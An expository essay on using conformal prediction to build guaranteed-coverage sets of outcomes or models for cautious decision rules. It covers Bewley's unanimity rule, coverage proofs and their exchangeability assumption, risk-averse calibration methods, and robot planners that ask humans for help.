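# Conformal prediction as a way to size an agent's set of plausible outcomes or models

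## What conformal prediction guarantees and what it assumes

Conformal prediction turns a single prediction into a set of possible outcomes that contains the true outcome with a probability the user picks beforehand. It works with any predictor, from a straight line fitted to a few points to a large neural network. Alexander Gammerman, Vladimir Vovk and their collaborators developed this statistical method from the late 1990s onwards, and most people use it to put error bars on forecasts.

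Suppose a cautious agent (a person, a firm or a program that chooses actions) acts only when acting looks better under every outcome or model it considers plausible. It could use conformal prediction to build that plausible set from past data, with a guarantee. The guarantee depends on one assumption about how past cases relate to the next one, and an agent that chooses its own actions can easily break that assumption.

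### A rule that one member can block

Bewley (2002), in *Knightian decision theory. Part I*, gave the cautious rule a precise form, in a paper that had circulated since 1986. He starts from the economist Frank Knight's distinction between risk, where people know the probabilities, and uncertainty, where they do not. Standard theory assumes that a person can rank any two options. Bewley drops that assumption and keeps the other usual ones, and he proves that the person's preferences then correspond to a whole set Π of probability distributions instead of a single one:

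x is preferred to y exactly when E_π[x] > E_π[y] for every π in Π,

where E_π[x] is the expected value of option x under the distribution π. For many pairs of options neither comes out ahead, so the theory needs something to say what happens then. Bewley adds an assumption of inertia. There is a status quo, and the person stays with it unless an alternative is preferred to it. Put together, the two parts give the unanimity rule: leave the status quo only for an action that every member of the set ranks above it. Bewley is candid that inertia is an extra assumption, which rationality permits and does not require. (The rival max-min rule, which picks the action whose worst result over the set is best, ranks all options and needs no status quo.)

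Some numbers that Bewley uses for a different purpose show how the rule works. A person has arranged to have 1 unit to spend in a bad year and 3 in a good one, and the utility of spending x is log(1 + x). Someone now offers insurance: each unit given up in the good year buys two units in the bad year. The person thinks that the probability p of a bad year lies somewhere between 1/6 and 1/3. For a small purchase, the expected gain per unit of cover is

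p/2 − (1 − p)/8 = (5p − 1)/8.

At p = 1/3 this is a gain of 1/12, and at p = 1/6 it is a loss of 1/48. The person refuses because they reject any purchase that loses at some value of p in the interval. They do not average over the interval, so it makes no difference that buying is favourable across four fifths of it (every p above 1/5), or that the possible gain is four times the possible loss. If they could narrow the interval to between 1/4 and 1/3, they would accept the same offer.

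Adding distributions to Π can never turn a refusal into an acceptance, so the size of the set affects how often the agent acts. With one distribution in Π, the agent is an ordinary expected-utility maximiser. With every distribution in Π, it accepts only actions that beat the status quo in every possible state of the world, and hardly any real action does. Bewley treats the "fatness" of Π as the measure of a person's uncertainty and suggests that entrepreneurs may be people with smaller sets. But his theory derives Π from preferences the person already has, so it gives no method for choosing how large to make the set when building an agent.

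### Outcomes and models

Bewley's set contains models. A model is a probability distribution over outcomes, or a rule that gives one for each situation and action. An outcome is what the agent observes after acting. Conformal prediction normally produces a set of outcomes, and the unanimity rule behaves differently on the two kinds of set.

If the set contains outcomes, an action must beat the status quo in every one of them. The insurance above costs money in a good year, so it fails whenever the set includes a good year. If the set contains models, the same purchase can pass, because a gain in the bad year can offset a loss in the good year when taking an expected value. Bewley's theorem also separates the two cases formally, because every distribution in Π gives every state positive probability. Π therefore cannot contain a single outcome, which amounts to a distribution with all its probability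 on one state.

The agent eventually sees the outcome, so it can count how often its sets contained what happened. It can't do the same for sets of models, because nobody ever sees the true model. This is why a guarantee for sets of outcomes can hold under very weak assumptions.

### Split conformal prediction, step by step

Split conformal prediction is the most widely used version. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates, 2026) presents it as a special case of a more general procedure. Here x is the situation, including the action under consideration, and y is the outcome. The user chooses a miscoverage level α, the permitted probability that the set misses the true outcome, and then proceeds as follows.

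1. Divide the past cases into a training part and a calibration part. Fit a predictor on the training part alone, and use it to define a nonconformity score s(x, y), a number that is large when y fits badly with the prediction for x. The simplest choice is the size of the prediction error, |y − f(x)|.
2. Compute the score of each of the n calibration cases, using the outcomes that actually occurred. Call these scores S₁, …, Sₙ.
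3. Let k = ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉, where the brackets mean rounding up to a whole number. Take the k-th smallest calibration score as the threshold q. If k is larger than n, set q to infinity.
4. For a new situation x, keep every outcome y with s(x, y) ≤ q.

The guarantee is P(Y ∈ C(X)) ≥ 1 − α, where X is the new situation, Y its true outcome and C(X) the set from step 4. It holds for any score function, though a poor one produces very large sets.

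The choice of score matters a great deal for an agent under the unanimity rule. The plain error score gives an interval of the same width in every situation. Where outcomes are very predictable, that interval includes far-fetched ones, and each of those can block an action. Dividing the error by an estimate of how noisy the situation is makes the interval wider in noisy situations and narrower in predictable ones. When the outcomes are categories, a common score is minus the predicted probability, so the set consists of all categories whose probability is above some cutoff. Only the order of the scores affects the sets. Shafer and Vovk (2008) point out in *A Tutorial on Conformal Prediction* that squaring a nonnegative score leaves the sets unchanged.

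Full conformal prediction, the more general procedure, does not split the data. It adds each candidate outcome in turn to the data as if it had happened, refits the predictor, and checks whether the candidate's score is unusual compared with the other scores. This makes better use of a small dataset but can require a very large number of refits.

### Why the set covers

The conformal guarantee depends on exchangeability. A list of random cases is exchangeable if reordering it doesn't change its joint distribution. Shafer and Vovk explain the idea with a bag of tiles. Joe observes a sequence of values, writes each on a tile, shakes the tiles in a bag and hands the bag to Bill. Bill knows the joint distribution and can see every value, but not the order. The sequence is exchangeable if Bill's probabilities for the order are the same as those of drawing the tiles from the bag at random. For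 a forecaster, the bag holds the calibration cases and the new case, and the values give no information about which case is new.

Let Sₙ₊₁ be the score of the new case with its true outcome. The agent cannot compute this score until it observes that outcome. The proof of coverage takes four lines.

1. The set contains the true outcome exactly when Sₙ₊₁ is no larger than the k-th smallest calibration score. This is step 4 of the procedure.
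2. That happens exactly when Sₙ₊₁ is among the k smallest of all n + 1 scores. If it exceeds the k-th smallest calibration score, at least k scores lie below it and its rank is k + 1 or worse. If it does not, at most k − 1 scores lie below it.
3. Sₙ₊₁ is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to n + 1, so its rank is k or better with probability k/(n + 1). *This line uses exchangeability, and no other line does.*
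4. Since k is at least (n + 1)(1 − α), that probability is at least 1 − α.

Ties between scores can only raise the coverage. Without ties, the coverage is exactly k/(n + 1), which exceeds 1 − α by at most 1/(n + 1). Wide sets are therefore due to the predictor or the score rather than to excess coverage.

The assumption is about cases, but line 3 applies it to scores. This is valid because the user applies one fixed function s to every case, old and new. This is also why calibration data is kept separate from training data. A predictor usually fits its training cases closely, so its errors on them are smaller than its errors on new cases, and a threshold based on them would be too low. Angelopoulos and colleagues set a less obvious version of this problem as an exercise, in which the user fits two predictors, picks the one with the smaller error on the calibration cases, and uses it with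 its own threshold. The guarantee no longer applies, because the choice of score depended on the calibration cases but not on the new case.

The training data can be almost anything, even data from another city or decade, provided that the calibration cases and the new case are exchangeable given the training data. If the training data match the new case poorly, the prediction sets get wider, but the coverage guarantee still holds.

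The proof establishes marginal coverage, an average over the random draw of both the calibration data and the new case. It does not establish conditional coverage, which would hold separately for each situation, group or chosen action. The stated probability also does not carry over to a particular set once it has been computed. Shafer and Vovk explain this with a bet. Before seeing any data, a forecaster with a 95% procedure can safely offer 19 to 1 odds that the set will contain the outcome, but may want to withdraw the offer after seeing the data and the set.

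When there are only two possible labels, the procedure sometimes returns both, which is certain to include the true label, and sometimes returns neither, which is certain to miss it. The empty set is a particular problem for the unanimity rule, because "every member ranks the action above the status quo" is then true of every action, including reckless ones. Anyone who uses conformal sets with this rule has to specify separately that an empty set means keeping the status quo.

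### What ninety-nine cases buy

If n = 99 and α = 0.1, then (n + 1)(1 − α) = 90, so the threshold is the 90th smallest of the 99 scores. Without ties, coverage is exactly 90/100.

Suppose a courier firm's program accepts or declines delivery jobs. Declining is the status quo, and accepting is better if the parcel arrives within 50 minutes. For one job, the predictor gives 40 minutes, and the 90th smallest error in the calibration data is 12 minutes, so the set runs from 28 to 52 minutes. The program declines because the set includes times over 50 minutes. Raising α to 0.2 would make the threshold the 80th smallest error. If that error is 9 minutes, the set runs from 31 to 49 minutes, and the program accepts. The job is the same in both cases, so the choice of α determined the decision, and conformal prediction doesn't specify what α should be.

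The 90% is an average over many possible calibration sets, and the firm has only one. If the cases are independent draws from one distribution and the scores are continuous, long-run coverage varies between calibration sets, following a Beta(90, 10) distribution. Only the ranks of the scores matter, so we can treat them as 99 uniform random numbers between 0 and 1, and the 90th smallest of those has this distribution. Its mean is 0.9 and its standard deviation is about 0.03. About 46% of calibration sets give coverage below 90%, and about 6% give coverage below 85%.

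An agent with one calibration set may well prefer a guarantee about the coverage that set gives, and it can get one that holds with high probability by raising the threshold slightly. If the firm takes the 94th smallest score instead of the 90th, the chance that coverage is below 90% falls from 46% to about 6%. The prediction sets also get larger, so the program declines more jobs. More calibration data would reduce the variation in coverage without enlarging the sets, because the standard deviation shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/√n.

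Angelopoulos and colleagues derive the Beta distribution for independent draws from a single distribution, which is a stronger assumption than exchangeability. If the cases are only exchangeable, the average guarantee still holds, but the coverage of a particular calibration set may be far from that average.

Very small values of α run into a hard limit. The threshold is finite only if k is no larger than n, which means

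(n + 1)(1 − α) ≤ n, or α ≥ 1/(n + 1), or n ≥ 1/α − 1.

Conformal prediction needs at least 9 calibration cases for α = 0.1, 99 for α = 0.01, and 999 for α = 0.001. With fewer, it returns the whole outcome space. The guarantee still holds, but the set excludes nothing, so an agent following the unanimity rule stays with the status quo unless an action beats it in every possible outcome.

Even with the minimum number of calibration cases, one freak case can determine the size of every set. For α = 0.001 the minimum is 999 cases, and the threshold is the largest of their scores. There is also a roughly 14% chance that the true miss rate is more than double the 0.1% target. The data requirement is hardest to meet where caution matters most. An agent that wants to miss a disaster no more than once in a million decisions needs 999,999 comparable cases with known outcomes, and nobody has that many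 for the kind of disaster people worry about. A statistician who assumed a bell curve could extrapolate into the tail from much less data, but conformal prediction can't do this because it doesn't assume any particular distribution.

### "Distribution-free" and shift

Statisticians call conformal prediction distribution-free because its guarantee holds whatever distribution generated the data, including distributions that are skewed or have several peaks or heavy tails. Classical methods often assume a particular family of distributions, and most nonparametric methods still assume some smoothness. Conformal prediction needs neither assumption, and its guarantee holds even with a poor predictor and at every sample size n.

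The distribution can be anything, but the calibration cases and the new case have to share it, so the guarantee doesn't hold if the distribution changes. Suppose the courier firm's prediction errors follow a bell curve centred on zero, and a snowy week doubles their spread. Intervals that used to contain the outcome 90% of the time now contain it about 59% of the time. The threshold is still 12 minutes because it depends only on old errors, and the program can't detect the change until late parcels accumulate.

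The rule for which outcomes count as plausible has the same weakness. If k of the n calibration scores are at least as large as s(x, y), the candidate outcome y stays in the set exactly when (k + 1)/(n + 1) is greater than α. With n = 99 and α = 0.1, y is dropped if nine or fewer calibration scores are at least as large as its own. Angelopoulos and colleagues show that this fraction is the p-value of a permutation test of the hypothesis that the old cases and the new case with outcome y are exchangeable.

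A low p-value therefore has two possible explanations. Either y will not happen, or y will happen and the new case does not belong with the old ones. Excluding y from the set assumes the first explanation. This is a concern for an agent that uses the set to avoid surprises, because if the second explanation is correct, the agent has excluded the outcome that occurs.

### Which data are exchangeable

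The standard example of exchangeable data is independent draws from one distribution. Another is sampling without replacement from a finite set, such as pulling files at random from a cabinet. These draws depend on each other, because no file can be drawn twice, but every order is equally likely.

Data can be exchangeable even when earlier outcomes affect later ones, as in Pólya's urn. The urn starts with one black and one white marble. Each marble is drawn at random and put back with another of the same colour, so drawing black makes black more likely on the next draw. Yet the sequence black, black, white has probability 1/2 × 2/3 × 1/4 = 1/12, and white, black, black has the same probability, 1/2 × 1/3 × 2/4 = 1/12. This holds for every reordering of any sequence of draws, so the draws are exchangeable. The exchangeability assumption fails only when reordering the outcomes can change their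 joint probability.

In practice, the order of the data often matters. Delivery times that rise as traffic worsens are not exchangeable, because the large values tend to come later in the sequence. The same problem arises when a sensor drifts, or when a model is calibrated in one hospital and used in another.

An agent can also break exchangeability through its own choices. Suppose an agent tries action A first, then repeats A if the result is good and switches to B if it is bad. If either action can turn out well or badly, the first two cases may be (A, bad) and then (B, good). Exchangeability requires the reverse order, (B, good) and then (A, bad), to be equally probable, but the reverse order has probability zero because the agent always starts with A. Exchangeability therefore fails with just two cases, even though nothing about A or B has changed. Any agent that learns from results and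 acts on what it has learned risks the same failure, and most useful agents do this.

Coverage can fall far below the promised level even if the calibration data have no flaws. Suppose the courier firm calibrates on the records of a human dispatcher who took local jobs 90% of the time and cross-town jobs the rest. Prediction errors never exceed 12 minutes on local jobs and always do on cross-town jobs. The threshold comes out at about 12 minutes, and the sets cover nearly all the local jobs and almost none of the others, which gives the promised 90% coverage on jobs like the dispatcher's. The program then takes over, finds that cross-town jobs pay better, and accepts little else. Its coverage drops to almost nothing, although only the mix of jobs has changed and the roads, couriers and predictor are the same. If the firm knows how the new mix of jobs differs from the old one, it can reweight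 the calibration cases to match, which is called weighted conformal prediction.

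## Sets of outcomes and worst-case choice

Suppose coverage holds, so the courier firm's program has a set of delivery times that leaves out the true time in at most 10% of cases. The program still needs a rule for turning the set into a decision. *Decision Theoretic Foundations for Conformal Prediction* (Kiyani, Pappas and colleagues, 2025) makes the strongest case that a cautious agent needs only such a set and a simple worst-case rule. It shows that, under one precise definition of "cautious", a cautious agent that knows the whole data distribution can do no better than one that sees only a well-designed set of outcomes.

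### A floor under the payoff

In their setting the agent sees a situation x, chooses an action a, and receives a payoff u(a, y) that also depends on the outcome y. The action does not influence the outcome: a patient has pneumonia or doesn't, whatever the doctor prescribes. For each situation the agent names an action a(x) and a number ν(x), the *utility certificate*, such that

P(u(a(X), Y) ≥ ν(X)) ≥ 1 − α.

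A certificate of 6 is a claim that the payoff will be at least 6. A fraction 1 − α of these claims must be true, averaged over situations, and the agent wants the average certificate to be as high as possible. Such an agent cares about the payoff level that a choice reaches with probability 1 − α, called value at risk in finance, and not about the average payoff.

### Why the worst member decides

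Kiyani and colleagues prove that the max-min rule is minimax optimal when the agent knows only that its sets C(x) have marginal coverage of at least 1 − α. This means that no other rule has a better worst case over all the data distributions that fit the coverage guarantee.

1. Take any rule for going from sets to actions, and any situation x. One distribution that fits the guarantee makes x occur every time, and makes the outcome the member of C(x) that is worst for the action the rule picks. The set always covers under this distribution, so the guarantee can't exclude it. The rule can therefore certify no more than that worst payoff, which is at most the max-min value.
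2. An agent that follows max-min and certifies the worst payoff in the set makes a true claim whenever the set contains the outcome. That happens with probability at least 1 − α.

The theorem is slightly weaker than it sounds. It takes the worst case over situations as well as outcomes, so only the situation with the lowest floor counts. A rule that matched max-min there and did a little worse elsewhere would tie with it. A better reason to use max-min is that, by definition, it gives the highest floor in every situation.

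### From policies to sets and back

Kiyani and colleagues prove that, for this objective, an agent with the full distribution has no advantage over an agent with only a set of outcomes, even though the set doesn't include the probabilities of its members.

Start with the best policy and certificate that anyone could find knowing the whole distribution. Define

C(x) = {y : u(a(x), y) ≥ ν(x)},

the outcomes for which the certificate would be true. The real outcome falls in this set exactly when the certificate is true, so the set has coverage of at least 1 − α. Max-min applied to the set finds a floor of at least ν(x), because the original action already has one. In the other direction, any sets with the right coverage give a policy and a valid certificate through max-min. The two problems therefore have the same best value.

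The set in this argument depends on the agent's payoffs, so an agent with different payoffs would need different sets. The theorem shows that some 90% set gives this agent all the information it can use, not that every 90% set does.

### What the best sets look like

Kiyani and colleagues find that set by choosing how much coverage to require in each situation. Let t be the probability that the set contains the outcome in situation x, and let θ(x, t) be the highest utility that some action can guarantee there with probability t. Lowering t raises θ(x, t). The agent may choose a different t in each situation as long as the average is at least 1 − α. The best choice of t in each situation maximises θ(x, t) + βt, where the weight β is the same in every situation and is set so that the average coverage is 1 − α. The set then consists of the outcomes for which the chosen action gives a utility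 of at least θ(x, t).

Sets of this form don't have to come from thresholding one score, which is easy to see with the payoffs that Kiyani and colleagues use for chest X-rays.

| Action | Normal | Pneumonia | COVID-19 | Lung opacity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No action | 10 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Antibiotics | 2 | 10 | 3 | 4 |
| Quarantine | 2 | 3 | 10 | 4 |
| More tests | 4 | 7 | 8 | 10 |

Suppose a patient is normal with probability 45%, has pneumonia with probability 30%, and has COVID-19 with probability 25%. If this patient's share of the coverage budget is 45%, the best choice is no action, with a floor of 10, and the set is {normal}. If the share is 55%, the best choice is more tests, with a floor of 7, and the set is {pneumonia, COVID-19, lung opacity}. Raising coverage has removed "normal" from the set, which can't happen with a single score because a looser threshold only adds outcomes.

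The permitted misses can also fall in the situations where a mistake does the most harm. Suppose that proceeding yields 6 for certain in nine situations out of ten and −100 for certain in the tenth, that waiting yields 0, and that the best payoff on the agent's list of possible outcomes is 10. With α = 0.10, the highest average certificate is 6.4, which the agent gets by certifying 6 in the safe situations and 10 in the dangerous ones. The second claim is always false, but one false claim in ten is within the limit. An agent that correctly certifies 0 in the dangerous situations averages at most 5.8. When a claim will be false whatever the agent does, the agent's action doesn't affect the objective. The construction in the proof then fills the empty set with the single best outcome, so the max-min rule chooses to proceed. A predictor good enough to recognise the dangerous situations makes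 this worse, because the method can then place its permitted misses there.

### Risk-Averse Calibration

The theory so far assumes that the agent knows the data distribution. Kiyani and colleagues' practical algorithm, Risk-Averse Calibration (RAC), replaces the true probabilities with a predictor's estimates and uses calibration data to correct for errors in those estimates.

1. Take any predictor that gives each outcome a probability. Use it to compute the floors, the actions and, for every price β, a set for each situation.
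2. For a new case, try each candidate outcome y in turn. Add the new case to the n calibration cases as if y had happened, and find the lowest β at which the sets contain the outcomes of at least a fraction 1 − α of all n + 1 cases.
3. Keep y if the new case's set at that β contains it.
4. Choose the max-min action for the outcomes kept, and give its floor as the certificate.

When y is the true outcome, step 2 treats all n + 1 cases alike, so coverage follows from exchangeability, as in split conformal prediction. A poor predictor lowers the certificates but not the coverage. Because the algorithm tries every outcome, it suits problems with few possible outcomes.

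Kiyani and colleagues tested RAC on a public collection of chest X-rays with the four labels in the table. They used 70% of the images to train a classifier, 10% for calibration and 20% for testing, and drew up the payoffs with ChatGPT as a proof of concept. At every α, RAC gave higher certificates than max-min applied to split conformal sets with three other scores. An agent that trusted a calibrated classifier and maximised expected payoff had the highest average payoff, but it chose no action for over 60% of the COVID-19 patients. RAC at α = 0.02 chose no action for under 10% of them, and its average payoff was less than 5% lower.

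A second test used MovieLens, a dataset of film ratings from 1 to 5. The utility of recommending a film was its rating minus 3, and the utility of not recommending it was 0. At α = 0.05, RAC recommended 75% fewer films rated 1 or 2, but its average utility was 15% lower.

The expected-payoff agent did best on the payoffs it had, so these comparisons do not show that it reasoned badly. If leaving a COVID-19 patient untreated is far worse than the table implies, one could use a cautious rule or correct the payoffs in the table.

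### A disaster outside the set

Suppose proceeding yields 10, 6 or −100, and waiting always yields 0. The −100 outcome has probability 3%, and the other two are equally likely. At α = 0.10, the set contains only those two, which together have 97% of the probability. The worst outcome of proceeding in that set is 6, so an agent using max-min proceeds. At α = 0.01, the set must contain all three outcomes, so the worst is −100 and the agent waits.

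In both cases, proceeding is worth 4.76 on average, so the agent with the smaller α turns down a good bet. A larger α can lead the agent to accept a bad one. If the disaster has probability 8%, proceeding loses 0.64 on average, but the set at α = 0.10 still leaves the disaster out, so the max-min agent still proceeds. Making the disaster a thousand times worse would not change the decision, because max-min doesn't use payoffs outside the set.

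Wang and Dobriban (2026), in *Optimal Decision-Making Based on Prediction Sets*, remove this blind spot by minimising expected loss instead of maximising a certificate. They consider every distribution that puts at least 1 − α of its probability on the set. (Such a collection of distributions is an ambiguity set, so their agent has a crude set of models as well as a set of outcomes.) For a given action, the worst of these distributions puts 1 − α on the worst member of the set and α on the worst outcome outside it, if that one is worse. The worst expected loss of action a is therefore

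L(a) = ℓ_in(a) + α · max(ℓ_out(a) − ℓ_in(a), 0),

where ℓ_in(a) and ℓ_out(a) are the largest losses inside and outside the set. The agent picks the action with the smallest L(a).

In the example with α = 0.10, the worst expected payoff of proceeding is 0.9 × 6 − 0.1 × 100 = −4.6, so this agent waits, while a max-min agent proceeds. If the set contains only the first two outcomes, the two rules disagree whenever α is above 6/106, or about 5.7%. They agree if no outcome outside the set is worse than the worst one inside, or if the outside loss multiplied by α is too small to change the choice.

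A smaller α does not always make this agent more cautious. When the disaster has a 3% probability, the agent waits at α = 0.10, proceeds at α = 0.05 and waits again at α = 0.01. At 0.05 the set excludes the disaster, so the agent can bound its probability at 5%. The agent loses that bound at 0.01 because the set then includes the disaster.

Counting losses from outcomes outside the set also means that far-fetched outcomes can again stop the agent from acting. If the disaster carries a loss of 1,000,000, the agent proceeds only when α is below about 6 in a million and the set still excludes the disaster. Under the data requirement in the first section, an α that small requires at least 166,667 calibration cases.

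Wang and Dobriban also design the sets to suit their rule, using an algorithm called Risk-Optimal Conformal Prediction (ROCP). Like RAC, it calibrates the weight given to coverage. But where it assigns no coverage, ROCP uses the full outcome space and chooses the action whose largest possible loss is smallest, so it waits in the dangerous situations of the earlier example. Its finite-sample guarantee is marginal coverage. The optimality argument assumes coverage in each situation separately, which conformal methods generally can't deliver, so L(a) is not a guaranteed limit on the average loss in any particular situation.

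Wang and Dobriban repeated the X-ray test over 20 random splits of the data. With the original payoffs turned into losses, RAC and ROCP had similar worst-case losses. ROCP had a slightly higher average loss but made fewer critical mistakes, meaning choices of the worst possible action for a sick patient. Wang and Dobriban then multiplied the losses for severe errors by ten. RAC's losses rose sharply as α grew, while ROCP's losses stayed stable. ROCP also almost eliminated critical mistakes, and its average loss nearly matched that of the agent that maximises expected payoff.

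Larger losses for errors can make the two rules disagree. Suppose the set is {normal} and α = 0.10. Under the original losses, no action has L = 0.1 × 10 = 1 and more tests has L = 6, so both rules choose no action. Under the larger losses, no action has L = 0.1 × 100 = 10 and more tests still has L = 6. Wang and Dobriban's rule now chooses more tests, having switched at α = 6%, while max-min still chooses no action.

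They found a similar pattern in a toy driving problem, where the agent has to judge from a camera image whether there is a hazard ahead, to the left or to the right. Their rule had lower losses than max-min at α = 0.03 and above when both used the same ordinary conformal sets.

### Max-min and unanimity

In the disaster example, waiting always has a payoff of 0. In such cases, the agent acts under both max-min and the unanimity rule exactly when some action's worst payoff is above 0. The two rules can disagree when waiting can also turn out well or badly.

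Suppose the set has two outcomes. Proceeding has a payoff of 10 in the first and 2 in the second, and waiting has a payoff of 0 in the first and 3 in the second. The worst payoff is 2 for proceeding and 0 for waiting, so an agent using max-min proceeds. An agent that requires unanimity does not proceed, because waiting is better in the second outcome.

Unanimity is stricter than max-min. If an action beats waiting in every member of the set, its worst payoff is also higher than the worst payoff of waiting, so max-min rules out waiting too. The example shows that the reverse doesn't hold. Max-min treats waiting like any other action, which seems right for a doctor whose patient may deteriorate without treatment. Unanimity fits an agent that must not leave anyone worse off than if it had done nothing. In the example, unanimity avoids a possible loss of 1 but gives up a possible gain of 10.

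Kiyani and colleagues don't discuss a status quo, but their theorems cover the unanimity rule if each payoff is measured as the gain over what the status quo would have yielded in the same outcome. Proceeding then yields 10 or −1 and waiting yields 0 in both outcomes, so a max-min agent waits. In general, the agent leaves the status quo exactly when some action yields a gain in every outcome in the set, and if several do, it picks the one with the largest assured gain. The certificate then gives the agent's gain over waiting. So the case for sets of outcomes extends to an agent that follows the unanimity rule, provided that the agent can tell what the status quo would have yielded.

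### When the action decides the outcome

Often the agent can't observe what would have happened under another action, because its action determines which outcome occurs. If the courier program declines a parcel, there is no delivery time to observe. Zheng and Jin (2026), in *Prediction Sets for Counterfactual Decisions*, extend the theory to such problems by giving each action its own outcome Y(a) and its own set C(x, a). The setting of Kiyani and colleagues is the special case in which all the Y(a) are the same. Max-min picks the action with the highest worst-case utility over its own set.

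When an agent chooses actions by max-min, 1 − α coverage for each action's set does not guarantee 1 − α coverage for the chosen action's set. Suppose that in one tenth of situations, action A would lead to a bad outcome that its set leaves out, and that the same is true of action B in a different tenth. Each set contains the true outcome 90% of the time. But leaving out a bad outcome raises a set's worst-case value, so the agent may choose A in the first tenth and B in the second. The chosen action's set then contains the true outcome only 80% of the time. With k actions, the miss rate can reach kα.

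Zheng and Jin therefore require *policy-coupled coverage*, meaning that the set for the action max-min chooses contains the resulting outcome with probability at least 1 − α. Under this condition they recover both main results, that max-min is minimax optimal and that well-designed sets lose nothing compared with the full distribution.

The condition is circular, since the sets determine the policy and the policy determines which sets must cover the outcome. Zheng and Jin's algorithm avoids this by first fixing the policy on separate data. It then calibrates on past cases in which the recorded action is the one the new policy would have taken, and gives more weight to cases where the old policy rarely took that action. This requires records of such cases, as well as the old policy's action probabilities or a good estimate of them. In simulations and an email-marketing experiment, they report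 valid coverage and higher payoffs than existing methods.

Policy-coupled coverage is still an average over everything the policy does, whereas *Conformal Risk-Averse Decision Making with Action Conditional Guarantee* (2026) concerns coverage for each chosen action. The unanimity agent has a further difficulty because its gain from acting is the difference between the outcomes of acting and waiting, and nobody observes both for the same case. The difficulty disappears if the status quo has a known payoff, as when declining a job pays nothing.

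### Acting or asking

An early application to robots used a simple version of the cautious rule. In *Robots That Ask For Help*, Ren, Dixit and colleagues (2023) built KnowNo, in which a language model plans for a robot and a human is available to help. If the robot is told to put "the bowl" in the microwave and there is a metal bowl and a plastic one, it should ask which bowl is meant.

The language model proposes four possible next steps, and the system adds a fifth option, "an option not listed here". The model then gives each option a probability. The nonconformity score is one minus the probability of the correct option, and the threshold is calibrated on 400 labelled cases. If the resulting set contains one option, the robot carries it out. Otherwise it shows the set to the human, who picks the correct option or stops the robot if the set doesn't include it. If the human is reliable,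 the plan fails only when the set misses the correct option, so the coverage rate is also the plan's success rate.

This is the unanimity rule with asking as the status quo. Each member of the set is a different view of what the person wants, and carrying out an option is better than asking only under the view that the person wants that option. When the set has two members, no option is better than asking under both.

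Tasks with several steps break exchangeability between steps, because what the robot does at one step affects what it sees at the next. Ren and colleagues therefore treat a whole task as one case. The score for a task comes from the step where the model gave the correct option its lowest probability. If the threshold admits the correct option at that step, it admits the correct option at every other step, so the robot can apply the same threshold one step at a time. The calibration tasks show what the robot would see after correct actions at every earlier step, so they already include the effect of those actions on later inputs. During deployment, the human's answers keep the robot on that correct path until a prediction set first omits the correct option.

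Ren and colleagues tested KnowNo on real robots using PaLM-2L, a Google language model. The tasks included sorting toy food over several steps according to a person's partly hidden preferences, with a 75% success target and 50 trials, and a single-step kitchen task with an 85% target. They compared KnowNo with Simple Set, an uncalibrated method that adds options from most to least probable until their probabilities sum to a chosen total. They tuned that total to match KnowNo's planning success in simulation.

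| Task and method | Correct plan | Task completed | Steps with help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting, KnowNo | 76% | 74% | 58% |
| Sorting, Simple Set | 76% | 72% | 72% |
| Sorting, no help | 41% | 38% | 0% |
| Kitchen, KnowNo | 87% | 76% | 67% |
| Kitchen, Simple Set | 87% | 75% | 81% |
| Kitchen, no help | 62% | 51% | 0% |

KnowNo's plans met both targets, but in the kitchen the robot completed only 76% of tasks against a target of 85%. The guarantee applies to the choice of plan and assumes that the robot perceives the scene correctly and can carry out the plan. The robot also relied heavily on human help, asking for it at least once in 92% of the sorting trials. When Ren and colleagues used GPT-3.5 instead, which favoured some answer letters over others, the rate of correct plans stayed at 87% and the rate of asking for help rose to 86%.

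Later work has mostly tried to reduce how often the planner asks for help. *CoFineLLM* (Wang, Vorobeychik and Kantaros, 2025) trains the language model to produce smaller sets. It repeatedly recomputes the conformal threshold during training and penalises the model when a set contains the correct action along with a rival. The method was tested on a small model, Gemma3-1B, which gave a simulated robot step-by-step instructions in a grid world. At a 95% target, the untrained model needed help at every step. Ordinary fine-tuning reduced this to 12.7% of steps, and adding the conformal penalty reduced it to 9.7%. The penalty also raised the share of missions completed without help from 41.2% to 49.8%. Most of the improvement therefore came from ordinary fine-tuning, which made the model a better planner.

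The assumption of exchangeability remains the main weakness. The survey *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) notes that it is less plausible when an agent takes a sequence of actions. Wang and colleagues tested one change of conditions by keeping the old threshold for 80 missions with new objects in a new layout. Coverage was 98.1%, above the 95% target, and the robot asked for help at 6% of steps. No theorem guaranteed that coverage, and planning may have been easier because the new grids had 15 cells instead of 36.

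## Sets of models with guaranteed coverage

A cautious agent with a set of models can accept an action that it would have to refuse with a set of outcomes, as the insurance example in the first section showed. The difficulty is making sure the set contains the true model.

### Nobody records the true distribution

Split conformal prediction sets its threshold by scoring the true value in each calibration case. This is easy for delivery times, because the courier firm can look up when each parcel arrived. To calibrate a set of models this way, the firm would need the true distribution of delivery times for each past job, but its records contain only one time per job. A delivery that took 43 minutes is consistent with a distribution that nearly always gives 43 and with one that gives anything from 20 to 90. Pooling similar jobs yields their average distribution, which may not be the distribution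 of any one job.

Javanmardi, Zargarbashi and colleagues (2025), in *Optimal Conformal Prediction under Epistemic Uncertainty*, call a credal set valid for an input if it contains the true distribution of labels for that input. In their example, every distribution in a valid set gives label A a probability between 0.6 and 0.7, label B between 0.3 and 0.4, and label C at most 0.1. The set {A, B} then contains the true label with probability at least 0.9 for that particular input, which is called conditional coverage. But they call it unrealistic to assume validity, and without this assumption they need calibration cases with known label distributions.

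### Every distribution on an outcome set

The simplest way to turn an outcome set C into a model set is to take every distribution that puts all its probability on C. This gives the agent nothing new. The expected payoff under such a distribution is a weighted average of payoffs in C, so it can't be lower than the worst of them, and the distribution concentrated on the worst outcome reaches that value:

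min over P on C of E_P[u(a, Y)] = min over y in C of u(a, y).

The max-min rule therefore picks the same action as before. The unanimity rule also gives the same result, because an action beats the status quo under all these distributions exactly when it beats the status quo in every outcome in C.

The true distribution usually isn't in this model set. Suppose C contains the true outcome with probability exactly 90% in every situation. The true distribution then puts 10% of its probability outside C, so the model set always excludes it. To include the true distribution, a model set has to allow some probability outside C. Wang and Dobriban's rule allows α, which is enough only if coverage holds in each situation separately.

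### Cases labelled with distributions

Split conformal prediction can be applied to distributions instead of outcomes if someone can supply a distribution for every calibration case. *Conformalized Credal Set Predictors* (Javanmardi, Stutz and Hüllermeier, 2024) does this for classification problems, assuming that such distributions are available.

1. Train a classifier that predicts a distribution g(x) over the labels.
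2. For each calibration case, measure the distance between the recorded distribution and g(x). One choice is total variation, which is half the sum of the absolute differences in probability.
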